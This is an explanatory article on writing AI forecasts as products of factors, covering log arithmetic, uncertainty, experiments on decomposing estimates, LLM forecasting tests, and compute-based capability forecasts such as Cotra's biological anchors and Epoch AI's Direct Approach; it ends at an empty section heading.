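# Forecasting AI as a Product of Factors, and Testing How Much Each Factor Matters

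## What it means to write a forecast as a product

A multiplicative forecast estimates an unknown quantity by multiplying a known quantity by a series of other numbers. Forecasters of artificial intelligence often use this form. To estimate how much computing power the largest AI training run will use in 2028, a forecaster can multiply the computing power used in today's largest run by the expected growth in spending and the expected growth in computing power per dollar. An economist can estimate AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of work tasks it affects, the share of those worth automating, and the saving on each one. People who worry about an AI catastrophe multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. The reasons for trusting this arithmetic differ from case to case.

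The measured starting value is the base quantity. Any quantity, rate or probability that enters the multiplication is a factor, and a factor that states how many times larger something becomes, often per year, is a multiplier. With B for the base quantity and m for the multipliers, the forecast is

Y = B × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the training run of xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs). It also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run a year later would take about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

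### Where the form comes from

The physicist Enrico Fermi was known for making good estimates from almost no data, and physics teachers still set "Fermi problems". In the standard example, students estimate the number of piano tuners in Chicago from the population, the share of households with a piano, how often a piano needs tuning, and how many pianos a tuner can tune in a year. Each of these quantities is easier to guess than the number of tuners, and with luck the guesses that are too high partly offset those that are too low.

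Frank Drake applied the method to alien civilisations in 1961, mainly to give a scientific meeting something to discuss. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, give the classic version, in which N is the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, n_e the number of habitable planets in each system that has planets, f_l the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears, f_i the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, f_c the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable, and L the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. Published answers range from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁸, a spread of eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

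The Kaya identity, which the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya developed, is the best-known product in climate research. It narrows an older formula, in which environmental impact equals population times affluence times technology, to carbon dioxide:

CO₂ = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (CO₂ / energy)

### Three products that look alike

The Kaya formula is an accounting identity, so it is true by definition and no observation could refute it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes it as F = P × (G/P) × (E/G) × (F/E), where P, G and E cancel to leave F on both sides. When two emissions scenarios differ, the identity helps a reader find the assumption responsible. The IPCC's *Analysis of Literature* uses it this way and warns that it does not imply causality.

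One identity used in AI forecasting is that training compute equals dollars spent times compute per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Multiplying these growth rates gives 5.2, close to its estimate of fivefold annual growth in compute. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the performance-per-dollar figure covers the years since 2023 and the compute figure covers the years since 2020.

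An identity can also hide a forecaster's ignorance about a factor calculated by division. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Dividing the first by the second gives a factor of about 1.8. This factor is correct by construction, but projecting it into next year requires an explanation of what produced it.

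A model is riskier because its product is right only if the factors actually combine by multiplication. The standard example in AI is effective compute, which is physical training compute times algorithmic efficiency, relative to a reference year. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute developers need to reach the same performance because their methods improved. Multiplying the two assumes, perhaps wrongly, that five times the compute with methods three times as efficient performs like fifteen times the compute with the old methods.

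Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, examined the claim using evaluations of over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their preferred version treats better methods as a steady yearly multiplier on model size and on training data. They also fitted versions in which better methods change how steeply performance improves with scale. Those explained between 88 and 91 per cent of the variation in results held back from the fit, nearly as much as the preferred version's 91 or so, so the data are compatible with multiplication but don't rule out the alternatives. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a more direct reason to doubt the claim, because in its experiments the efficiency gain depended on the scale of training. At the performance of a small Transformer (the network design behind current language models) that takes 10¹⁵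 FLOP to train, the total gain was only about 7.9 times. If the gain does depend on scale, no single efficiency multiplier holds for both small and large runs.

The last kind of product is a chain of conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of a step given that all earlier steps have happened, written with a vertical bar for "given":

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

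This rule is exact if each probability is conditional on everything before it. In *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024), the forecaster Molly Hickman applied it to the six steps in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's analysis of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. Her probabilities were 80, 95, 80, 60, 55 and 80 per cent, and their product is 16.1 per cent. She then tried a colleague's breakdown of the risk into motive, means, opportunity and the chance that all of these coincide, and got 1.7 per cent, so multiplying correctly did not make her judgments consistent with one another.

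Real formulas mix different kinds of factors. The Drake equation multiplies a rate, in stars per year, by a length of time, in years, which gives a count. Most of the factors between those two are fractions, each conditional on the one before. Checking the units is a quick test of whether a product makes sense.

### Why forecasters take logarithms

The natural logarithm, ln, turns multiplication into addition:

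ln Y = ln B + ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln mₙ

A ratio's size in log points is its natural logarithm, so when ratios are multiplied, their log points add. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3 (rounded from what Ho and colleagues found), then effective compute grows by a factor of 15 each year, or 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71 log points.

| | Multiplier per year | Log points per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
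|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| Effective compute | 15 | 2.71 | 1.18 | 3.1 months |

Every column after the first restates the multiplier in other units, which sources use interchangeably. The doubling time in years is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the log points per year. The reciprocals of doubling times add, so if one factor doubles every 5.2 months and the other every 7.6 months, their product doubles every 1 / (1/5.2 + 1/7.6) = 3.1 months. Ho and colleagues use the same rule to combine progress in the use of model size with progress in the use of data.

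Log points also show how much of the growth each factor supplies. Compute accounts for 1.61 of the 2.71, or 59 per cent, which is hard to see from "5 times 3". Log points also make long horizons easy to calculate. Three years at this rate is 8.12 log points, a multiplier of 3,375.

When growth is slow, adding the factors' percentage growth rates gives nearly the same result as multiplying the factors. The IPCC breaks down the long-run growth of energy-related carbon dioxide as 1 per cent a year from population plus 2 from income per head, minus 1 from falling energy use per unit of GDP and minus 0.3 from cleaner energy, for a total of 1.7 per cent. Exact multiplication gives 1.68. For 2010 to 2019, *Emissions trends and drivers* (Dhakal, Minx and colleagues, 2022) gives the same four terms as 1.2, 2.3, −2 and −0.3, which add up to 1.2. Adding percentages doesn't work for growth as fast as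 AI's. Growth of 5 times a year is an increase of 400 per cent, and growth of 3 times is an increase of 200 per cent. Their sum, 600 per cent, would mean a multiplier of 7, less than half the true 15.

### The statistics a product needs

A forecaster rarely knows a factor exactly, so each factor has a range of possible values, and it is hard to intuit how these ranges combine. For example, the median and mean of a product can be far apart. The median is the value that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

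Sandberg and colleagues show this with an invented case. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star hosts a civilisation, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to the midpoint, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it being empty would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they instead drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of draws. The mean is still 100 civilisations, but the median works out at about 9, because a minority of draws with mostly high factors raises the mean. When they recombined published estimates of the real Drake factors, the gap was wider, with a median of 100 and a mean of 53 million. Anyone who reports a single estimate from such a distribution has to say whether it is the mean or the median.

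A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a bell curve. A product of many independent factors with similar uncertainty tends to be close to lognormal, because its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve. A lognormal quantity is as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it.

Variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The mean of a lognormal quantity exceeds its median by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation in log points. The mean is about 5 per cent higher than the median at σ = 0.3 and more than seven times the median at σ = 2.

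When the errors in two factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of 4 to 6 times for the yearly growth in training compute. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, so it falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. If both factors are treated as lognormal, these ranges imply standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.27 in their natural logarithms. The squares sum to about 0.09, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of about 0.30, and the product's 90 per cent range around 15 runs from about 9 to 25.

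Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (exactly together). If the two errors had a correlation of +1, their standard deviations would add, and the range would widen to about 8 to 29. At −1, the errors would partly cancel, and the range would narrow to about 12 to 19.

Even the widest of these ranges may be much too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty within one method and one period. The 3 is good enough to show the arithmetic, but it is doubtful as an estimate of current progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year, using models from 2023 to 2025. Its measure is broader, since it includes improvements made after the main training run and follows the cheapest models to reach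 each level of capability. Replacing the 3 with this range would change the product from 15 times a year to between 80 and 300.

Elasticity is the percentage change in a result when an input changes by one percent. In a pure product, every factor has an elasticity of one if the others stay fixed, so a one percent error in any factor changes the forecast by one percent. Some factors, however, could plausibly be wrong by more than others.

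### How the form misleads

Correlated errors are mistakes in two factors that tend to occur together. In the Drake literature, they often come from the author's outlook. Sandberg and colleagues note that answers depend heavily on whether an author is an optimist or a pessimist, and the same outlook can bias every guess in the chain in the same direction. Shared data can instead cause errors in opposite directions. MIRI uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so if those estimates were too high for recent models, compute growth would look too fast and algorithmic progress too slow, and the product would be more reliable than either factor.

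Causal dependence means that changing one factor in the world changes another, which is a problem even when every present value is known exactly. People who build emissions scenarios often assume that fast economic growth replaces old equipment sooner, which lowers energy intensity, the energy needed per unit of output. For this reason, *the global kaya identity* (2014), a post about the IPCC's use of the formula, cautions that a 1 per cent rise in income per head might come with less than a 1 per cent rise in emissions. If a forecaster raises income and leaves energy intensity unchanged, the identity still holds, but the forecast describes a world that would not occur.

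Some inputs do not combine by multiplication. In a product, doubling one factor always offsets halving another, but when one input is a bottleneck, increasing the others does not make up for it. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that in automated AI research with millions of virtual researchers, the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine their work could cap progress. Multiplying the number of researchers by the output of one would miss that cap.

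## Choosing the factors

A forecaster can write almost any quantity as a product in several ways, and the choice can change the answer a lot. Hickman's two breakdowns of AI risk gave probabilities that differed by a factor of almost ten. Psychologists call breaking a quantity into parts "decomposition", and since the 1970s they have tested whether it makes estimates more accurate. It tends to help when the factors are easier to estimate than the whole, but people are poor at judging in advance whether they are.

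### Experiments on human judgment

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students questions with known answers, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students guessed directly. The others estimated the US population, the size of the average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each Polaroid owner used in a year, and the share of the film that was colour. The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 5 means the estimate was five times too high or too low.

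The study made 13 comparisons across three groups of students. Estimates built from factors were significantly more accurate in nine of them and slightly worse in one. When students estimated how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64 per cent of direct guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of estimates built from factors. Splitting a question into factors helped most on the topics the students knew least about. In one group, it made no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which had a median error ratio of 1.3 with either method. In the same group, it cut the error ratio for the number of postcards entered in a radio contest from 831 to 148, though the estimate was still too inaccurate to be useful.

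MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting an estimate into factors helped only with large, unfamiliar numbers. They first sorted the questions from a similar 1988 study. On six questions with answers of at least 10 million and wide disagreement among participants, splitting cut the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. On five questions with smaller answers and less disagreement, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. They then ran a new experiment with 280 people and ten questions.

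| Question | True answer | Error ratio, direct guess | Error ratio, built from factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
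| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement for the six large numbers, but that figure is the median difference between the two error ratios. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about 4 times. Only the gains on area, accidents and wheat were statistically significant.

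Splitting failed most badly on the question about Argentine immigrants, where it made the estimates almost ten times worse, even though the median guess for one part, the US population, was off by only a factor of 2. People's guesses for each part varied as widely as their direct guesses for the total, so splitting had replaced one hard question with several.

MacGregor and Armstrong suggest checking for this by asking a group of people for both a direct estimate and a factor-based one, and keeping the direct one if people agree on it more closely. In their own experiment, this check would have rejected the most successful split, which was for car accidents. People's direct guesses agreed more closely than their factor-based estimates did, but the direct guesses were wrong by a factor of 93.

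How easy the parts feel to estimate is not a reliable guide to choosing factors either. *Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) asked people for a range of possible values for each quantity instead of a single number. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants said that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. Yet splitting had no significant effect on the accuracy of the medians or on how well the ranges matched the truth. It also made no difference whether the experimenters or the participants chose the factors. Direct estimates tended to be too low, while estimates built from factors tended to be too high.

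MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting a quantity only when people can estimate its parts "more accurately or more confidently" than the quantity itself. Henrion and colleagues' result is a reason to be wary of relying on confidence alone. The review recommends splitting mainly for very uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or in unfamiliar units, and warns that products are especially sensitive to correlated errors. It also suggests splitting the same quantity in several ways and reconciling the results. Hickman similarly advises averaging several breakdowns and giving more weight to the ones that make more sense.

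There is less evidence on probabilities. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments in which business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Their probabilities were more accurate, and more consistent across repetitions, when they derived them from conditional probabilities tied to a related event. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which the blogger niplav (2024) quotes, noted that few studies had compared forecasts split into parts with a control group. It warned that splitting can backfire when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra judgments tire people.

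Almost all of these studies asked about existing facts, and most participants had to answer without looking anything up. AI forecasters can look up today's training compute or chip prices, but they also have the harder task of predicting future values, such as next year's growth rate.

### Why splitting can help or hurt

Suppose an AI company has 200 million users, of whom 5 per cent pay $200 a year, so its annual revenue is $2 billion. One outsider guesses $20 billion directly, which is ten times too high. Another guesses that there are 400 million users and that 2.5 per cent of them pay $400 a year. Each of these three guesses is off by a factor of 2, but their product, $4 billion, is also off by only a factor of 2. In log points the errors are +0.69, −0.69 and +0.69, which sum to +0.69. If all three guesses had been too high by a factor of 2, the answer would have been $16 billion, which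 is eight times too high.

The second outsider was fairly lucky. Independent errors only partly cancel, and each new factor adds another error. If three factors have independent errors and each is typically off by a multiple of k (one standard deviation on a log scale), their product is typically off by a multiple of k^√3, or about k^1.73.

| Typical error in each of three factors | Typical error in the product if errors are independent | Error in the product if all three are wrong by that much in the same direction |
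|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 3 times | 6.7 times | 27 times |
| 4 times | 11 times | 64 times |

If a direct guess is typically off by 10 times, splitting the forecast into three factors is worthwhile only if the typical error in each factor is below about 3.8 times. With six factors, the limit is about 2.6 times. Both limits are lower if the errors tend to go in the same direction.

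This fits the experiments quite well. A direct guess at the number of car accidents was so bad that even an estimate built from mediocre factors could be more accurate. Direct guesses at the number of US presidents were typically only 23 per cent off, so using factors could bring almost no improvement.

### What happens when language models split questions

In 2024, niplav tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Asking the model to list the necessary conditions, estimate each conditional probability and multiply the probabilities improved its average log score from −0.439 for direct forecasts to −0.206, where 0 is perfect. But for the direct forecasts, niplav told the model to give only a number, so the improvement may have come from letting it reason at all, which is close to niplav's own interpretation.

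*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled test, which compared 37 prompts with a plain request on 100 questions and four models from 2024. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Asking for a Fermi estimate worsened the score by 0.008, splitting the event into parts worsened it by 0.007, and splitting the time period improved it by 0.008, but none of these effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. Telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way, by updating a starting probability on evidence, clearly worsened the score, by 0.030. Scores averaged a little over 0.2.

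Small models can make an estimate worse by splitting it into factors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had open models list factors for Fermi problems and used a calculator to multiply them. The average error grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.5, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5 to 66.9 per cent. Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute this to the choice of factors, since the calculator did the arithmetic. Giving the models ready-made templates for splitting a problem cut the error slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They tested no frontier or reasoning models, so the result may not apply to those.

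The results for stronger models are more encouraging, though neither of the two main tests isolates the effect of splitting. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) used an AI agent to write three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the results before making the final forecast. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, with overlapping confidence intervals. The sub-forecasts served only as extra reading and were not multiplied together. They also drew on more research, some of it two days more recent.

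AuditForecast, the system described in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026), uses multiplication to make forecasts. It starts from a base probability, which it calculates with a quantitative model where a suitable one exists. It converts that probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplies the odds by one number for each further piece of evidence. Each multiplier is an estimate of how many times as likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. For example, a base probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25. Evidence with a multiplier of 3 raises the odds to 0.75, a probability of 43 per cent.

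Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast with three models on questions that resolved in April and May 2026. With every model and question set, it scored better than an agent that searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose, improving the Brier score by 0.001 to 0.042. Much of that improvement could be due to the quantitative model and the more focused searches, so the more relevant comparison is between AuditForecast with and without its multipliers. The multipliers improved the score in every setting.

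A forecaster might also ask a model which factors to use. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus events many times each, and looked for the factual questions on which the forecasts differed. They also asked models to list these questions in advance. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if shuffled at random. Before one game, for example, the model listed the question of whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed on how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game.

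The models may still have named the right factors for predicting the games, because repeated forecasts can all make the same mistake about something important. But someone who gets a list of factors from a model should also run the forecast several times and look at where the runs differ.

### Rules for choosing factors

The units of the factors must cancel to leave the units of the answer. Chip makers report speed in FLOP per second, so multiplying dollars spent on chips by FLOP per second per dollar gives the speed of a cluster. To get the size of a training run, a forecaster also needs the length of the run in seconds and the share of the chips' top speed that it achieves. The wording of factors can also fail to match. The Polaroid question had students estimate the share of families with a camera and then the film used per camera "owner". If two people in a family used the camera, a student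 who took "owner" to mean one person would have gotten too low a total, even if both estimates were reasonable.

Each factor should also have its own evidence, because asking the same source again adds little. Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged thirty answers from the same model to the same question, and this reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent because each model made much the same mistake every time. Changing models helped somewhat more, but different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Three growth rates taken from one analyst's spreadsheet are likely to share errors too.

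When a factor can't be measured separately, it should stay inside a larger factor that can be. Suppose the outsider estimating the AI company's revenue knows the number of users and the revenue per user, each to within a factor of 2. Multiplying the two gives a typical error of a factor of about 2.7. If the outsider instead ignores what the accounts show and splits revenue per user into the share who pay and the price they pay, guessing each to within a factor of 4, the typical error grows to a factor of about 8, even though the formula looks more complete.

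Hickman made a related mistake in September 2022, when she forecast whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed ways he might lose the post, such as death, retirement or a coup, gave each a small probability, and calculated a 72 per cent chance that none would happen. The average forecaster on the same site gave him a 94 per cent chance of staying, and he kept the post. Hickman later wrote that it was easy to keep thinking of new ways and very hard to judge how unlikely each was. She had also treated them as independent, although a leader who retires cannot also be deposed.

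### Counting an improvement twice

Double counting is easy to miss because each factor can be correct on its own. To catch it, AuditForecast checks whether the base probability already reflects a piece of evidence. If the base comes from a company's current share price, for example, last week's news is probably already in it. AuditForecast also checks whether two pieces of evidence have the same underlying cause. If so, it merges them or drops one. In the example above, evidence with a multiplier of 3 moved a forecast from 20 to 43 per cent. Two articles about the same event, each given a multiplier of 3, would move it to 69 per cent.

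In AI forecasts, this is most likely to happen with post-training, the training developers give a model after the main run, for instance to improve its reasoning or its ability to follow instructions. Suppose that better post-training halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance each year. A forecaster could count this gain as part of algorithmic efficiency or give it a separate multiplier of 2.

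Whether to include a separate factor of 2 a year for post-training depends on how the algorithmic figure was measured. Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 3 times a year is based on how well models predict text, which mostly leaves out gains from post-training, so multiplying it by 2 to get 6 would be reasonable. MIRI's broader estimate of 16 to 60 times a year already includes those gains. Multiplying it by 2 would count them twice, and after three years the forecast would be 8 times too high.

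The compute factor can also overlap with post-training. Part of the yearly gain from post-training may come from developers using more compute for it. If the compute factor includes that compute, the post-training multiplier should cover only the gain from better methods. To check for overlap, the forecaster can imagine that one specific improvement never happened and see which factors would have to change. If two factors include the same gain, the forecaster needs to narrow one of the definitions or merge the factors.

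## Building a capability forecast from compute and algorithms

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability often compare the computing power that the largest training run will use in each future year with the computing power that the capability requires. The forecast date is the first year in which the projected amount reaches the required amount. Both amounts must be measured in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power.

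### From dollars to effective compute

Effective compute in year t is a product of three factors:

E(t) = S(t) × H(t) × A(t)

S is the dollars a developer spends on the run, H is the FLOP each dollar buys, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year. S times H is the physical compute.

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a training run this year and gets 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. These round numbers are invented, chosen to give a run about the size of Grok 4's. Spending then grows 3.5-fold a year, compute per dollar 1.49-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold.

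| Year | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Physical compute (FLOP) | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5 billion | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | $1.75 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 3 | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 | $6.1 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 9 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 3 | $21 billion | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 7.1 × 10²⁸ | 27 | 1.9 × 10³⁰ |

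The run in year 3 performs 7.1 × 10²⁸ operations. Matching its performance with the methods of year 0 would have taken 1.9 × 10³⁰. If a capability requires 5 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP, a thousand times the starting value, the developer can reach it between years 2 and 3.

The requirement has to use the same reference year as A. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines a requirement "with 2020 algorithms" as the amount of compute with which experts in 2020 could have trained the system, given roughly two to five years to experiment and design the run. A forecaster who takes a requirement based on 2023 methods but multiplies compute by all the algorithmic progress since 2020 counts the progress from 2020 to 2023 twice. If algorithms improve threefold a year, this overstates effective compute by a factor of 27. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the forecast date is then 1.2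 years too early.

### Cotra's model of 2020

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known early forecast of this kind. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra based the compute requirement on the human brain. She estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and raised this to 10¹⁶ for an AI model, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. Training such a model would take around 10³⁰ FLOP times its "horizon", the number of seconds it has to act before it gets one useful piece of feedback.

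Nobody knew the right horizon, so Cotra spread her probability over several hypotheses. She gave 20 per cent to horizons of up to about 1,000 seconds, 30 per cent to horizons from there to a million seconds, 15 per cent to longer ones, and 10 per cent to a requirement based on the size of the human genome. She gave 5 per cent to the lowest requirement, the computation a brain does while growing up (about 10²⁴ FLOP), and 10 per cent to the highest, the computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution (about 10⁴¹ FLOP). She gave the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that none of these was enough.

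*Transformative AI and Compute* sets out the other side of Cotra's comparison. She assumed that compute per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain, and that spending on one training run could rise to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a total gain of between 10 and 100,000 times. Evidence from image recognition suggested a faster halving time of 16 months, but Cotra used a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on efficiency at that task.

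Her hardware factor was also partly a product of smaller factors. She multiplied 3 for more efficient transistors, 6 for chips designed for deep learning, and three separate factors of 2 for cheaper production to explain how compute per dollar might rise about 144-fold in 20 years. That is a doubling every 2.8 years, close to the 2.5 she used.

A rough calculation for 2050 combines the factors, ignoring the limits on hardware and algorithms. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and twelve doublings raise that about 4,000-fold. One per cent of US GDP in 2050 might be $500 billion, which would buy 2 × 10³² FLOP. Better algorithms halve the compute needed twelve times, which multiplies the total by another 4,000 to about 8 × 10³⁵ effective FLOP. This is near the top of the range for the middle group of horizons, 10³³ to 10³⁶. Cotra's median, with the limits included, was about 2050, which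 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now describes as implausible.

### Epoch's Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI published a similar model with a different way of setting the requirement. Its "Direct Approach" starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's prediction error L falls as developers add parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the model) and training data D:

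L = L₀ + a / N^0.34 + b / D^0.28

L₀ is the error that would remain however large N and D became. As the other two terms shrink, a judge needs to read more of the model's text to tell it from a human expert's. Epoch AI set the required compute at the level where the judge would need roughly as much text as a scientific paper contains, with an 80 per cent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It also estimated how much more text a human judge would need than an ideal statistical test. The median was 53 times as much, and the middle 70 per cent of estimates ran from about 10 to 290 times. Both ranges came from polls of Epoch AI's staff, who called the second one perhaps the most subjective input in the model.

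Epoch AI treated the result as an upper bound, because developers might find a method that needs less compute than imitating human experts this closely. It then reduced the gap between the result and 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of its size. This judgment could cut the requirement a hundredfold, for example from 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰.

On the other side of the comparison, the largest run of 2023 cost an estimated $61 million at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Spending then grew by 2.5 to 3.5 times a year (an 80 per cent range) until it approached a limit, which Epoch AI set as a share of world output. Algorithmic efficiency grew at a rate based on image recognition, about 2.5 times a year, with an adjustment for the change of field. It had a limit too. To apply such limits, Epoch AI replaced a projected value v with

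l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

where l is the limit. When v is much smaller than l, the formula gives nearly v. When v equals l, it gives 63 per cent of l, and it never goes above l.

Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times, and counted the runs in which effective compute exceeded the requirement. This happened by 2030 in 57 per cent of runs and by 2050 in 85 per cent, with a median date of 2029. Epoch AI presented these results as an illustration of what trends imply, not as its overall view.

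The model's median is about two decades earlier than Cotra's, and faster growth is a large part of the reason. Spending alone grew about threefold a year. In Cotra's forecast, spending doubled every two years from 2025, so her three factors together grew only about 2.5-fold a year.

Until October 2023, the model assumed that spending would grow by 34 to 91 per cent a year, based on the largest training runs. Epoch AI then switched to the trend for all significant runs, which it considered sounder, and the midpoint rose from about 1.6 times a year to about 3 times. A trend based on more runs is less noisy, but the model applies it to the cost of the largest run, which may grow at a different rate from the others.

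### Growth in compute and in chip performance

If training compute kept growing about fivefold a year until 2030, the largest runs could use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Chip supply is a reason to doubt that training compute will keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute used for a training run grew fivefold a year, its share of newly sold computing power would double every year. Starting from 1 per cent, that share would reach 100 per cent in less than seven years. Longer training runs could delay the limit a little.

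In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be conservative. Their total is lower than the 15 used earlier partly because their investment factor describes spending on computing hardware in general over the past decade, while the factor of 5 in the earlier estimate describes the largest training runs since 2020. Their figure suits estimates of how many copies of an AI system the world could run, but a forecast of the leading model should use the growth of the largest run.

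Compute per dollar grows much more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. The fitted growth rate is 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Nvidia's GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which also works out to about 49 per cent a year.

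The average combines a slow period until mid-2024, when performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year, with a fast one since, when it roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecast for next year therefore depends on when the next generation of chips arrives. The measure also covers only the chips' advertised peak performance and leaves out the rest of the server. It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so performing twice as many operations at half the precision does not raise a chip's score. Developers who train at lower precision can therefore get more FLOP per dollar than the 49 per cent figure implies.

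### Catching up and advancing the frontier

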